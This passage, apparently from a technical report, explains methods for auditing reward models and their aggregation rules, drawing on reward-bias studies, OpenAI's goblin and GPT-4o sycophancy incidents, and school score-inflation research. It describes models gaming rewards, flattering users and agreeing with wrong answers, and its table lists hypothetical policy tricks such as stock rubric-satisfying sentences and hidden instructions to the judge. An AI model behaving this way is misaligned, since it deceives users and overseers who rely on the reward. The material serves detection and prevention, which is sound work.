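An auditor should report both how often a reward model favors the flattering version and how often its choices differ from people's on individual pairs, because the overall rates can match even when the individual choices differ. The reward models favored flattering versions roughly as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on about 40% of the pairs. If a reward model and a group of people each favor the flattering version half the time, but independently of each other, their choices will differ on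 about half the pairs.

Crowdworkers made the human choices for every attribute except vagueness, and they can prefer something the blueprint excludes. If they prefer a confident tone in medical answers regardless of the evidence, the reward's agreement with them doesn't justify rewarding that tone. People's choices help to settle whether an attribute is irrelevant when the blueprint doesn't specify.

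### Testing whether preferences survive a change

Even when an irrelevant change doesn't raise the reward, it can make the reward model worse at telling good responses from bad ones. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using pairs where the better response is known. It computes the reward model's confidence in the better response, σ(r(better) − r(worse)), before and after altering the pair. If the gap between the two rewards shrinks from 2 to 0.5, confidence falls from 88% to 62%. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly, so an accuracy test would miss the drop.

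They use ten alterations, which they call perturbations:

| Changes to the prompt | Changes to the responses |
|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Synonyms for key words |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | A longer, more detailed version |
| A random username at the end | Markdown formatting |
| A meaningless web link at the end | Translation into another language |
| Typing errors | Translation plus length and Markdown |

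For each perturbation, the method subtracts the new confidence from the old one for every pair. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so an average drop of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives 0.5. To see whether chance could explain it, a permutation test flips the signs of the drops at random many times and recalculates the test statistic. If c of B random versions give a statistic at least as large as the real one, then

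p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

With five pairs, if confidence drops in every one, p is about 0.03, because only one of the 32 possible sign patterns gives a statistic that large. Zang and colleagues chose this test because the drops were often far from normally distributed. A reward model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a tolerance the auditor sets.

Ten tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent and nothing is wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures. It finds the largest k for which the k smallest p-values are all at most 0.05 × k/10, and reports those k tests as failures. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.2. Five tests would count as failures at the ordinary 5% level, but only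 three do here, because the fourth p-value would have to be at most 0.02 and the fifth at most 0.025. Zang and colleagues use a version that relaxes the threshold for groups of tests where real effects seem common. If all five tests involve changes to the responses, and the procedure estimates that half of such changes have no effect, their thresholds double and all five count as failures.

The audit covered 26 reward models on chat, math, code and safety questions. In the chat results, 22 models lost significant confidence under at least one perturbation, and 15 did so under both prompt and response changes. (The paper's text gives 21 instead of 15, which doesn't match its table.) Translation hurt 22 models and synonyms hurt 20. A meaningless web link after the prompt hurt 13, while longer responses hurt only four. The models were much more robust on math and code than on chat and safety.

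Some of these drops may be justified, because a synonym can blur the distinction that made one response better, and a translation can lose it. An auditor should therefore have people judge a sample of the altered pairs.

The test can also miss a bias that optimization would exploit, because the paper's definition alters both responses in a pair. If a reward adds one point to any response with Markdown, both responses gain a point, the gap between them stays the same, and the reward passes. A policy trained on that reward would still learn to use Markdown everywhere. RATE would detect the bonus because it compares a response that has the attribute with one that doesn't.

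Zang and colleagues also tested whether their measure predicts training results. They took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train two policies, one on clean data and one on perturbed data. The higher the risk score, the less often the policy trained on perturbed data beat the one trained on clean data (rank correlation −0.881). Choosing models from the two extremes inflates this kind of correlation, and ten models is a small sample. The experiment also tested training with noisy prompts and varied styles, so it doesn't show how far a policy would exploit a bias in ordinary training.

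### Which biases a linear correction removes

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for known biases: three recent models from the Skywork family, a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one called DeBERTa. It also tried to remove all but one of these biases from the models' embeddings without retraining.

The correction assumes that the bias corresponds to one direction in the embedding. To find the direction for length, Fein and colleagues average the embeddings of verbose answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length one. Call this direction p. They then remove from each embedding h the part that lies along p:

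corrected h = h − (p · h) p

With a reward of w · h, this correction changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). It does nothing if the score doesn't depend on the direction p, and it removes anything useful that lies along p.

To measure length bias, they used grade-school math problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a verbose version of the correct answer, nearly three times as long. A reward model without length bias would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often in either version. The table shows how often each one did, in percent:

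| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward long answers, which accounts for all of its 83.7%. It doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length. The four newer models are biased toward short answers, probably because their developers trained them on data meant to remove the bias toward long ones. An auditor who tested only for a preference for long answers would have passed all four. The correction closed most of the gap in three of the four, but only about a quarter of it in Skywork-Llama-8B.

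All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", they chose it over an incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. They also scored wrong answers higher when stated flatly than when stated with doubt. Training a policy on a medical reward with this bias would teach it to state guessed doses confidently. After correction, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

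A related experiment shows that a correction can make a reward model worse. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether reward models preferred high confidence on the questions they got right. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferring high confidence and being correct from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, where the same directions apparently carried information about correctness.

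Position bias, in which the score depends on where an option appears in a list, was only partly removable. On multiple-choice math problems, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

Sycophancy was hard to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly by itself and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the linear correction reduced this rate in AllenAI-Llama-8B from 50% to 36%. But when the model was wrong by itself and the user was right, the rate at which it followed the user also fell, from 83% to 37%. The model seems to represent agreement with right and wrong users along the same direction, so a linear correction weakens both.

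The last bias was toward the styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues argue that no simple linear correction could remove this bias, because style is entangled with content. But these are plain correlations, with the weakness described above, so responses typical of a good model may score higher because they are good.

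The linear corrections lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. Training may then exploit some other bias instead, which is worth checking after the corrections are made.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked it to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

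With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase. This time the company split the traffic by personality, a setting that changes the model's tone. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language that undercuts pretension, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

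The instructions could explain some playfulness, but mentions of creatures also seemed to rise from one model to the next, which suggested that training was amplifying them. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

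The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs contained the words, the policy wrote them more often, and some of its outputs then became training examples for supervised fine-tuning. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) has since recreated the habit in a dataset for studying how such behavior spreads. To produce the data, a small model answered ordinary questions under a similar prompt, with an added instruction to always include a goblin.

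OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to Codex to limit mentions of goblins.

Comparing outputs within tasks is much better than a plain correlation, because it rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But it isn't an intervention, and an output with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, which is what this reward was meant to encourage. RATE could separate the two effects by replacing each goblin with an equally playful image and then putting it back. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it examined or how large the differences were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them showing higher scores for the creature words. If each dataset were a fair coin toss, 16 or more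 would show higher scores about 1.3% of the time.

### Which test would have found them

RATE would have detected the reward for mentioning goblins before training, for perhaps the price of a dinner, if someone had chosen goblins as the attribute to test. So would a regression on a "mentions a goblin" label. Reward Auditor would have missed it, since none of its ten perturbations adds a creature and a bonus given to both responses in a pair would cancel out. A blueprint wouldn't have helped either, because a single goblin in a playful answer is harmless. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the context needs, and people can't detect recurrence when they judge one response at a time.

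Probably no one would have put goblins on a list of candidate biases in advance, but some methods generate the list automatically. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose and refine candidates, and found a bias toward redundant spacing, which few people would have guessed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 scored pairs, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and arrived at six candidate biases, including one toward polished or prestigious language. But if one response in 200 mentions a goblin, there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 responses in those 50 pairs does.

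A cruder method requires no guesses. The auditor runs best-of-16 sampling on 10,000 prompts and counts how many winners contain each word. Suppose 1% of the 160,000 responses contain "goblin". If the reward ignores the word, about 100 of the winners should contain it. If the word doubles a response's chance of winning, about 200 will, a difference of ten standard deviations. A strict correction for testing 20,000 words requires nearly five. The sampling has to use the Nerdy instructions, because "goblin" is much rarer without them. The auditor then tests flagged words with RATE, since a word may win only because it tends to appear alongside other features that the reward favors.

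The count fails for rarer words. If one response in 1,000 contains "goblin", the expected numbers are 10 and 20, a difference of about three standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish the word from the false alarms. The auditor then needs more samples or has to repeat the count during training, when the policy uses the word more often. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* recommends comparing a word's frequency with a matched baseline. The reference policy's answers to the same prompts are a natural choice.

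By November 2025, a researcher had named the words, and OpenAI counted how often its models used them. OpenAI says it compared the rewards for outputs with and without those words only after GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause.

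## Checking how reward components combine

A reward can have a component for every row of the blueprint and still underrepresent some rows in the total, which is all that training acts on. A component for correct doses does little to discourage wrong ones if its scores barely vary, or if easy extras can make up for the lost points. Auditors therefore have to test the combined reward as well as each component.

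### Nominal and effective weights

Suppose a medical reward is 0.7A + 0.3B, where A scores accuracy and B scores thoroughness. The developer chose these weights because accuracy matters more. Among responses to the same prompt, A and B are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0. The variance of the total is

0.7² × 0.2² + 0.3² × 1.0² = 0.0196 + 0.09 = 0.1096

B (thoroughness) contributes 0.09 of the total variance of 0.1096, or 82%. If both components are normally distributed, the total ranks a random pair of responses the same way as B 86% of the time and the same way as A (accuracy) only 64% of the time. Thoroughness largely determines the ranking, even though accuracy has more than twice the weight.

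In educational measurement, 0.7 and 0.3 are the nominal weights, and the shares of variance, 18% and 82%, are the effective weights. Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, give the general formula for a component i with weight wᵢ:

contribution of i = wᵢ² × Var(i) + the sum of wᵢwⱼ × Cov(i, j) over every other component j

The effective weight is this contribution divided by the total variance. Shear and Nath calculated effective weights for Colorado's ratings of 420 high schools. The state had given students' academic growth the largest nominal weight, 40%, because growth reflects a school's work better than average achievement does. But growth scores varied much less between schools than achievement scores, and growth had the smallest effective weight of the three components, 28.7%.

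A negative correlation between components can lower A's effective weight further. If A and B correlate at −0.5, perhaps because longer answers contain more errors, A's contribution becomes 0.0196 − 0.021 = −0.0014, an effective weight of about −2%. Higher-scoring responses are then slightly less accurate on average.

Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's unique contribution is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. The formula for effective weights also squares the nominal weights, so nominal weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give effective weights of 84% and 16% even if A and B had equal spreads. An auditor should therefore look for reversals like Colorado's and not expect nominal and effective weights to match. The variances must also come from responses to the same prompt, because training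 compares those responses. A component's scores can vary greatly between easy and hard prompts but hardly at all among answers to the same prompt.

### How training changes the weights

Effective weights change whenever a component's spread does. NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, describes an extreme case in which classroom observations make up half of a teacher's evaluation but every teacher gets the same observation score. The other half then determines all the differences between teachers. A reward component reaches this state once the policy satisfies it in every response. If A's standard deviation stays at 0.2, B's effective weight falls as follows:

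| Standard deviation of B | Effective weight of A | Effective weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1% |

To track this, the developer has to store every component's score, not just the total. At each checkpoint, the auditor can take eight responses to each of 500 prompts, calculate the variances and covariances within each prompt, average them across prompts, and put the averages into the formula.

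The table suggests that training will improve B first and A later. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *GDPO* when they trained a model on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward, which was easier to earn, neared its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell before recovering. With a larger model, halving the nominal weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect.

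The training method can add to the imbalance. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several responses to a prompt and uses as its training signal how many standard deviations each response's total reward lies above or below the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that for large groups and uncorrelated components, each component's correlation with this signal equals the weighted component's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In the example, that gives 0.42 for A and 0.91 for B.

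Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of a readability score and an accuracy score as the reward. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output, a simplified English sentence, scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56. A real Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The English sentence's accuracy score was only 0.12 lower than the translation's, and anyone who had scored both outputs before training would have seen the problem.

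The proposed remedy is to divide each reward component by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them together. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the resulting model's translations to the starting model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

Equalizing reward components can also amplify noise. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied rubrics whose judge gives each criterion a continuous score. A criterion's real influence is its weight times the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet it and responses that don't. Equalizing the gaps means dividing each criterion's scores by its gap, which enlarges the errors of criteria with small gaps. When they did this using correct labels, the share of response groups that one judge ranked perfectly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Capping extreme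 scores instead raised the share to 77.2%.

Fan and colleagues also found that the importance weights supplied with their dataset often failed to improve the ranking. But they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response meets, so weighting some criteria more heavily was unlikely to help. The result doesn't show that importance weights are useless for measuring quality.

### How easy points pay for a critical failure

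A component with a low effective weight may still work as intended. If only one answer in 100 gives dangerous advice, the safety score will hardly vary, but it may still penalize that one answer heavily. The auditor also needs to know how many points on other components would offset a failure. Testing specialists call a scoring rule compensatory if strength on one part can offset weakness on another, and conjunctive if an answer must pass every part.

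A weighted sum is compensatory. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why an optimizer is drawn to this. If pᵢ is the probability that the policy meets criterion i, and W is the total weight, then

expected reward = the sum of (wᵢ / W) × pᵢ

Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. Sending a patient to the right level of care may earn as many points as a reminder to drink water, although it takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks and the reminder takes almost no skill. A policy that maximizes expected reward collects the easy points first. The paper bases this argument on the objective and does not prove that training has this result.

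The argument can be tested without training a model. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The four columns combine the same rubrics in different ways. For the third column, a language model also rewrote each group of criteria as one description, ending with a clause on what makes the answer fail.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | Groups, rewritten | Whole checklist judged at once |
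|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that drops its key advice and names one extra item scores about 6 points higher, if the two effects add. The other rules mostly remove the reward for naming items, but they penalize deleting the key advice only slightly. Even the largest penalty is only about twice the score change from a harmless paraphrase. An auditor who got these results would have reason to worry about all four rewards.

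### What changed when only the aggregation changed

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on each version of the reward. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed, question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. This language model agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another. The trained models' scores are averages over three runs.

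| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Whole checklist judged at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
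| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The resulting policy answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text. The policy trained on rewritten groups met both criteria in 5,277 characters. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because answers 42% shorter did hardly any better.

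The paper calls the weighted sum the weak point, and the comparison does show that aggregation matters. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, but no rule recovered more than about two fifths of the loss. The last row suggests that the criteria were also incomplete. Adding one criterion, which asks the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the asker, recovered 8.2 points with the weighted sum left in place. Some improvement was likely, because that criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria. Combined with the rewritten groups, it brought appropriateness to 43.1. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed incomplete rubrics for the same kind of decline, and these results suggest that both explanations are partly right.

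The damage also depends on the subject. On a common measure of appropriateness, training on the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Choosing a rule

An invented rubric for a question about stroke symptoms has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which, sending the patient to emergency care, is critical. Answer X meets the critical criterion and five others, while Answer Y meets all except the critical one. For the second rule, the criteria form three groups: three on urgent care, including the critical one, four on background and three on follow-up. Answer X meets all the criteria on urgent care and follow-up, and none on background.

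| Rule | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Conjunctive groups, where a group counts only if all its criteria hold | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Minimum threshold, where failing the critical criterion gives zero | 0.6 | 0 |
| Whole-checklist judgment | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

A **weighted sum** lets the policy learn from every criterion, and anyone can read the weights. It suits tasks where breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and the rewritten groups scored 61.1. A sum can also protect a critical criterion if its weight exceeds all the others combined. Here that takes a weight of more than 9, and then one mistake by the judge on that criterion can change about half the reward. Tripling the critical weights in rubrics of around 30 criteria was probably far too small an increase to test this.

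Conjunctive groups give little reward for meeting one criterion in isolation. If the policy meets the other two criteria in a group with independent probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, meeting the third adds only 20% of the group's weight on average. But the groups' scores are still added together, which is why Answer Y wins in the example. In one of the paper's rubrics, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the emergency recognition group carries 59 of 233 points, so an answer that fails it can still score 75%. The group for possible causes of the pain carries 118 points, because a group's weight is the sum of the weights of its original criteria.

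Large groups also magnify judging errors. If a judge checks eight criteria separately and wrongly fails each one 8% of the time, a perfect answer passes all eight only about half the time. When the researchers merged everything into one group, about two thirds of the sets of eight sampled responses received identical rewards, and GRPO learns nothing from those sets. Partial credit within groups worked about as well as strict pass or fail, so the researchers don't attribute the benefit to strictness. A more precise alternative is to record which criteria depend on which. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) does this with a graph, so that advice on spacing doses, for example, could lose its credit when the dose itself is wrong. This requires a person or model to identify the dependencies correctly for each rubric.

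**Minimum thresholds.** *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise the reward is the weighted sum. Liu and colleagues used a milder version, giving the length reward only when the answer was correct. Used with their own training method, this condition raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a hard math contest, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

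A threshold can't guide training when every response fails it. If the policy passes 5% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no passing response 66% of the time. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a veto rule and a rule based on the lowest criterion score with an equally weighted sum. All three models scored 3 to 4 points lower on average across six benchmarks when trained with either rule than with the sum. Those averages don't count dangerous failures separately, so they don't show whether a threshold prevents them.

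Huang and colleagues' own method moves weight away from criteria that high-reward responses already satisfy. This improved the averages but would be risky for a critical criterion. With their settings, a criterion at 90% of its maximum score gets about a twenty-fifth of the weight of one at 50%, so a rare failure on it lowers the reward very little.

**Whole-checklist judgment.** A judge that reads the whole checklist at once can detect when a critical failure spoils the answer. In medicine, this worked as well as the rewritten groups and required no grouping. In science, where the criteria ask for substantive derivations, it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues against single verdicts because differences on other criteria can mask an improvement on one. A single verdict also hides the weights, but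 an auditor can estimate them by making an answer fail one criterion at a time and recording how far the score drops.

A reasonable design for the medical reward would put thresholds on the few rows where a failure can kill someone, such as doses and the level of care, and sum the rest. The blueprint should list the rows with thresholds. If the policy rarely passes a threshold at first, the developer can train on the sum until it passes more often.

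### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the goblin case, one reward component appears to have started the habit. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blames an earlier failure on a combination of changes. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

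The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's usual pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published behavior guidelines discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some had concerns about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favorable results over the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call." The company has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to letting qualitative concerns block a release.

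OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more tentative than its record of what it did and saw. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to tip the model toward sycophancy. It believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account reports no reward weights, component scores, or training runs with one change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

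The explanation is plausible, because small changes to a reward can cause harm in combination even when each is harmless alone. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.6 points below an honest one on the primary reward. One new signal adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer, and another adds 0.3. The honest answer still scores higher by 0.2 points with only the first signal, and by 0.3 with only the second. With both, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.1, so training starts to favor flattery.

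An auditor can look for such reversals before training by scoring pairs of honest and flattering answers under every combination of the planned reward signals. Three new signals give eight combinations, and if the auditor stores each component's scores, calculating all eight takes almost no extra compute. These scores don't reflect changes to memory or training data, so the auditor needs training runs to test how those changes interact with the reward.

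## Held-out checks and deliberate attacks, as used in school testing

The checks described so far examine a reward before anyone has tried hard to raise it. American schools have decades of experience with tests whose scores people try hard to raise, because officials reward or punish schools for their scores and teachers respond by preparing students for the test. Ho and Polikoff (2025) note in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that evidence of a test's validity under low stakes is not enough to justify using it for accountability. Measurement researchers have developed two further checks that also suit reward models. They plant questions that teachers could not have prepared for, and they invite people to try to fool the scorer.

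### Why scores can rise faster than learning

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, set out a way to tell real gains from inflated ones. They treat a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning anything that affects a student's score or the conclusions people draw from it. Each element has two weights. Its test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes:

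test weight of element i = ∂(score) / ∂(performance on element i)

An element's inference weight is how much it matters to the intended conclusion, such as that a student knows eighth-grade mathematics. The percentages in the medical blueprint are inference weights. A test can only sample a large subject, so many elements that matter have a test weight of zero.

When stakes are low, this does little harm, because students who do well on the tested elements usually do well on the others. Suppose a subject has ten equally important elements and the test covers four. If teachers concentrate on those four, performance might rise by 10 points on each of them and fall by 5 on each of the other six. The score would rise by 10 points but mastery of the subject by only 1, so 9 points of the gain would be score inflation.

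*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes how teachers respond to such a test. The third column below adds invented examples of similar behavior by a policy.

| Response | In a school | In a policy trained on a medical reward | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | More time, harder work or better methods | Reasons more carefully about the patient's problem | Rises with real quality |
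| Reallocation | Drops untested material to make time for tested material | Stops asking clarifying questions and adds details that the rubric rewards | Each measured part is accurate, but the total overstates quality |
| Coaching | Has students memorize 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 instead of learning the Pythagorean theorem | Ends every answer with a stock sentence that satisfies the criterion on emergency care | Even the measured part is misleading |
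| Cheating | Changes students' answers | Hides instructions to the judge in its answer | Rises without any gain in quality |

Reallocation exploits construct underrepresentation, while coaching mostly exploits irrelevant easiness. An auditor needs different test items to detect each.

A reward and an independent measure can rank ten policies identically even when most of the gain in reward is inflation. A dispute over school testing shows why. Education Week (2003) reported on a study led by Jay P. Greene, which found that schools with high scores on state tests also tended to score high on independent ones. Greene argued that if teaching to the test were a serious problem, it would have made the two sets of scores diverge. Koretz replied that what matters is whether the gains are meaningful. If inflation adds 10 points to every school's state score, the correlation with an independent test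 doesn't change.

Score gains often differ widely between state tests and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no consequences for schools. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which scores rose two to six times as much on state tests as on NAEP. In one state, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP.

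### Audit items inside the live test

NAEP is an imperfect check because it covers only three grades, uses a different scale, and students have little reason to try. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, therefore propose adding two kinds of audit item to the high-stakes test itself. Content audit items cover important material that the ordinary questions omit. Style audit items cover the same material as ordinary questions but in an unfamiliar form. For example, if every question on the Pythagorean theorem has a whole-number answer, a style audit item might give students a calculator and a triangle whose sides aren't all whole numbers.

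They describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit items enter the test. Two designs include them from the first year, either as one fixed block or as several rotating blocks. This gives a baseline from before anyone prepared for the test, but the designers have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit. A third design adds the items a few years later, when the patterns are visible in old tests and in commercial preparation books. By then it is too late to collect that baseline, so if students answer 80% of the ordinary questions correctly and 60% of the new ones, the new ones may simply be harder. The fourth design combines early and late items, and the fifth tries the late items on students elsewhere who aren't under pressure from that test.

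An auditor of a reward model can largely avoid this dilemma by saving the reference policy and having it answer new prompts later. School testers can't do the same, because they can't give a new question to students as they were three years ago. The auditor can therefore write audit items after reading the trained policy's responses and still get a clean baseline.

### Three trials in New York

Koretz and colleagues tested the idea on New York State's math tests in three grades. They chose New York because its scores were already known to be inflated. Over the testing program's first three years, the average eighth-grade score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over the four years spanning that period.

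To write the audit items, the researchers traced four stages at which a test becomes narrower than its subject. Officials choose what goes into the standards, test makers choose which standards to test, and the wording of each standard and the design of each question narrow the test further. They compared several years of questions on each standard, looking for omissions and repeated patterns.

| Study | Where the audit items appeared | Audit items per student | Main weakness |
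|---|---|---|---|
| A | A separate statewide trial of new questions | 6 | Small samples, and students may not have tried hard |
| B | The live tests | At most 4 | Very few items |
| C | The live tests, after the state began testing neglected standards | More than in A or B | The researchers didn't choose the items, which were all of one type |

The audit items in these studies had no earlier baseline, so the researchers compared groups of students. Teachers have the strongest incentive to coach students who scored just below the proficiency cutoff the year before. If coaching inflates scores, the gap between scores on ordinary and audit items should be wider for those students. Many of the trials found this wider gap, and the gap was also related to school poverty. But a number of trials found no such pattern.

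The null results show that a clean audit does not rule out inflation. The inflation in New York was real, so the audits that found nothing had missed it, perhaps because they had too few items or because inflation was similar across the groups. Koretz and Béguin describe an earlier study in Kentucky that compared reused questions with new ones and also had mixed results. In three of four comparisons in mathematics, the new questions were somewhat harder relative to the reused ones in schools whose scores had risen most, but there was no such pattern in reading.

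### Finding the items that changed

With a baseline, an analyst can look for inflation in individual items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if two groups with the same overall proficiency have different chances of answering it correctly. The groups can be this year's students and last year's. Koretz and Béguin use a standard model of test answers:

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(α(θ − β))

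Here θ is the student's proficiency, β is the item's difficulty, α is how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones, and γ is the chance of a correct guess. If students become more proficient, θ rises and they answer all the items correctly more often. If they have only prepared for familiar questions, those questions seem to get easier while the audit items don't.

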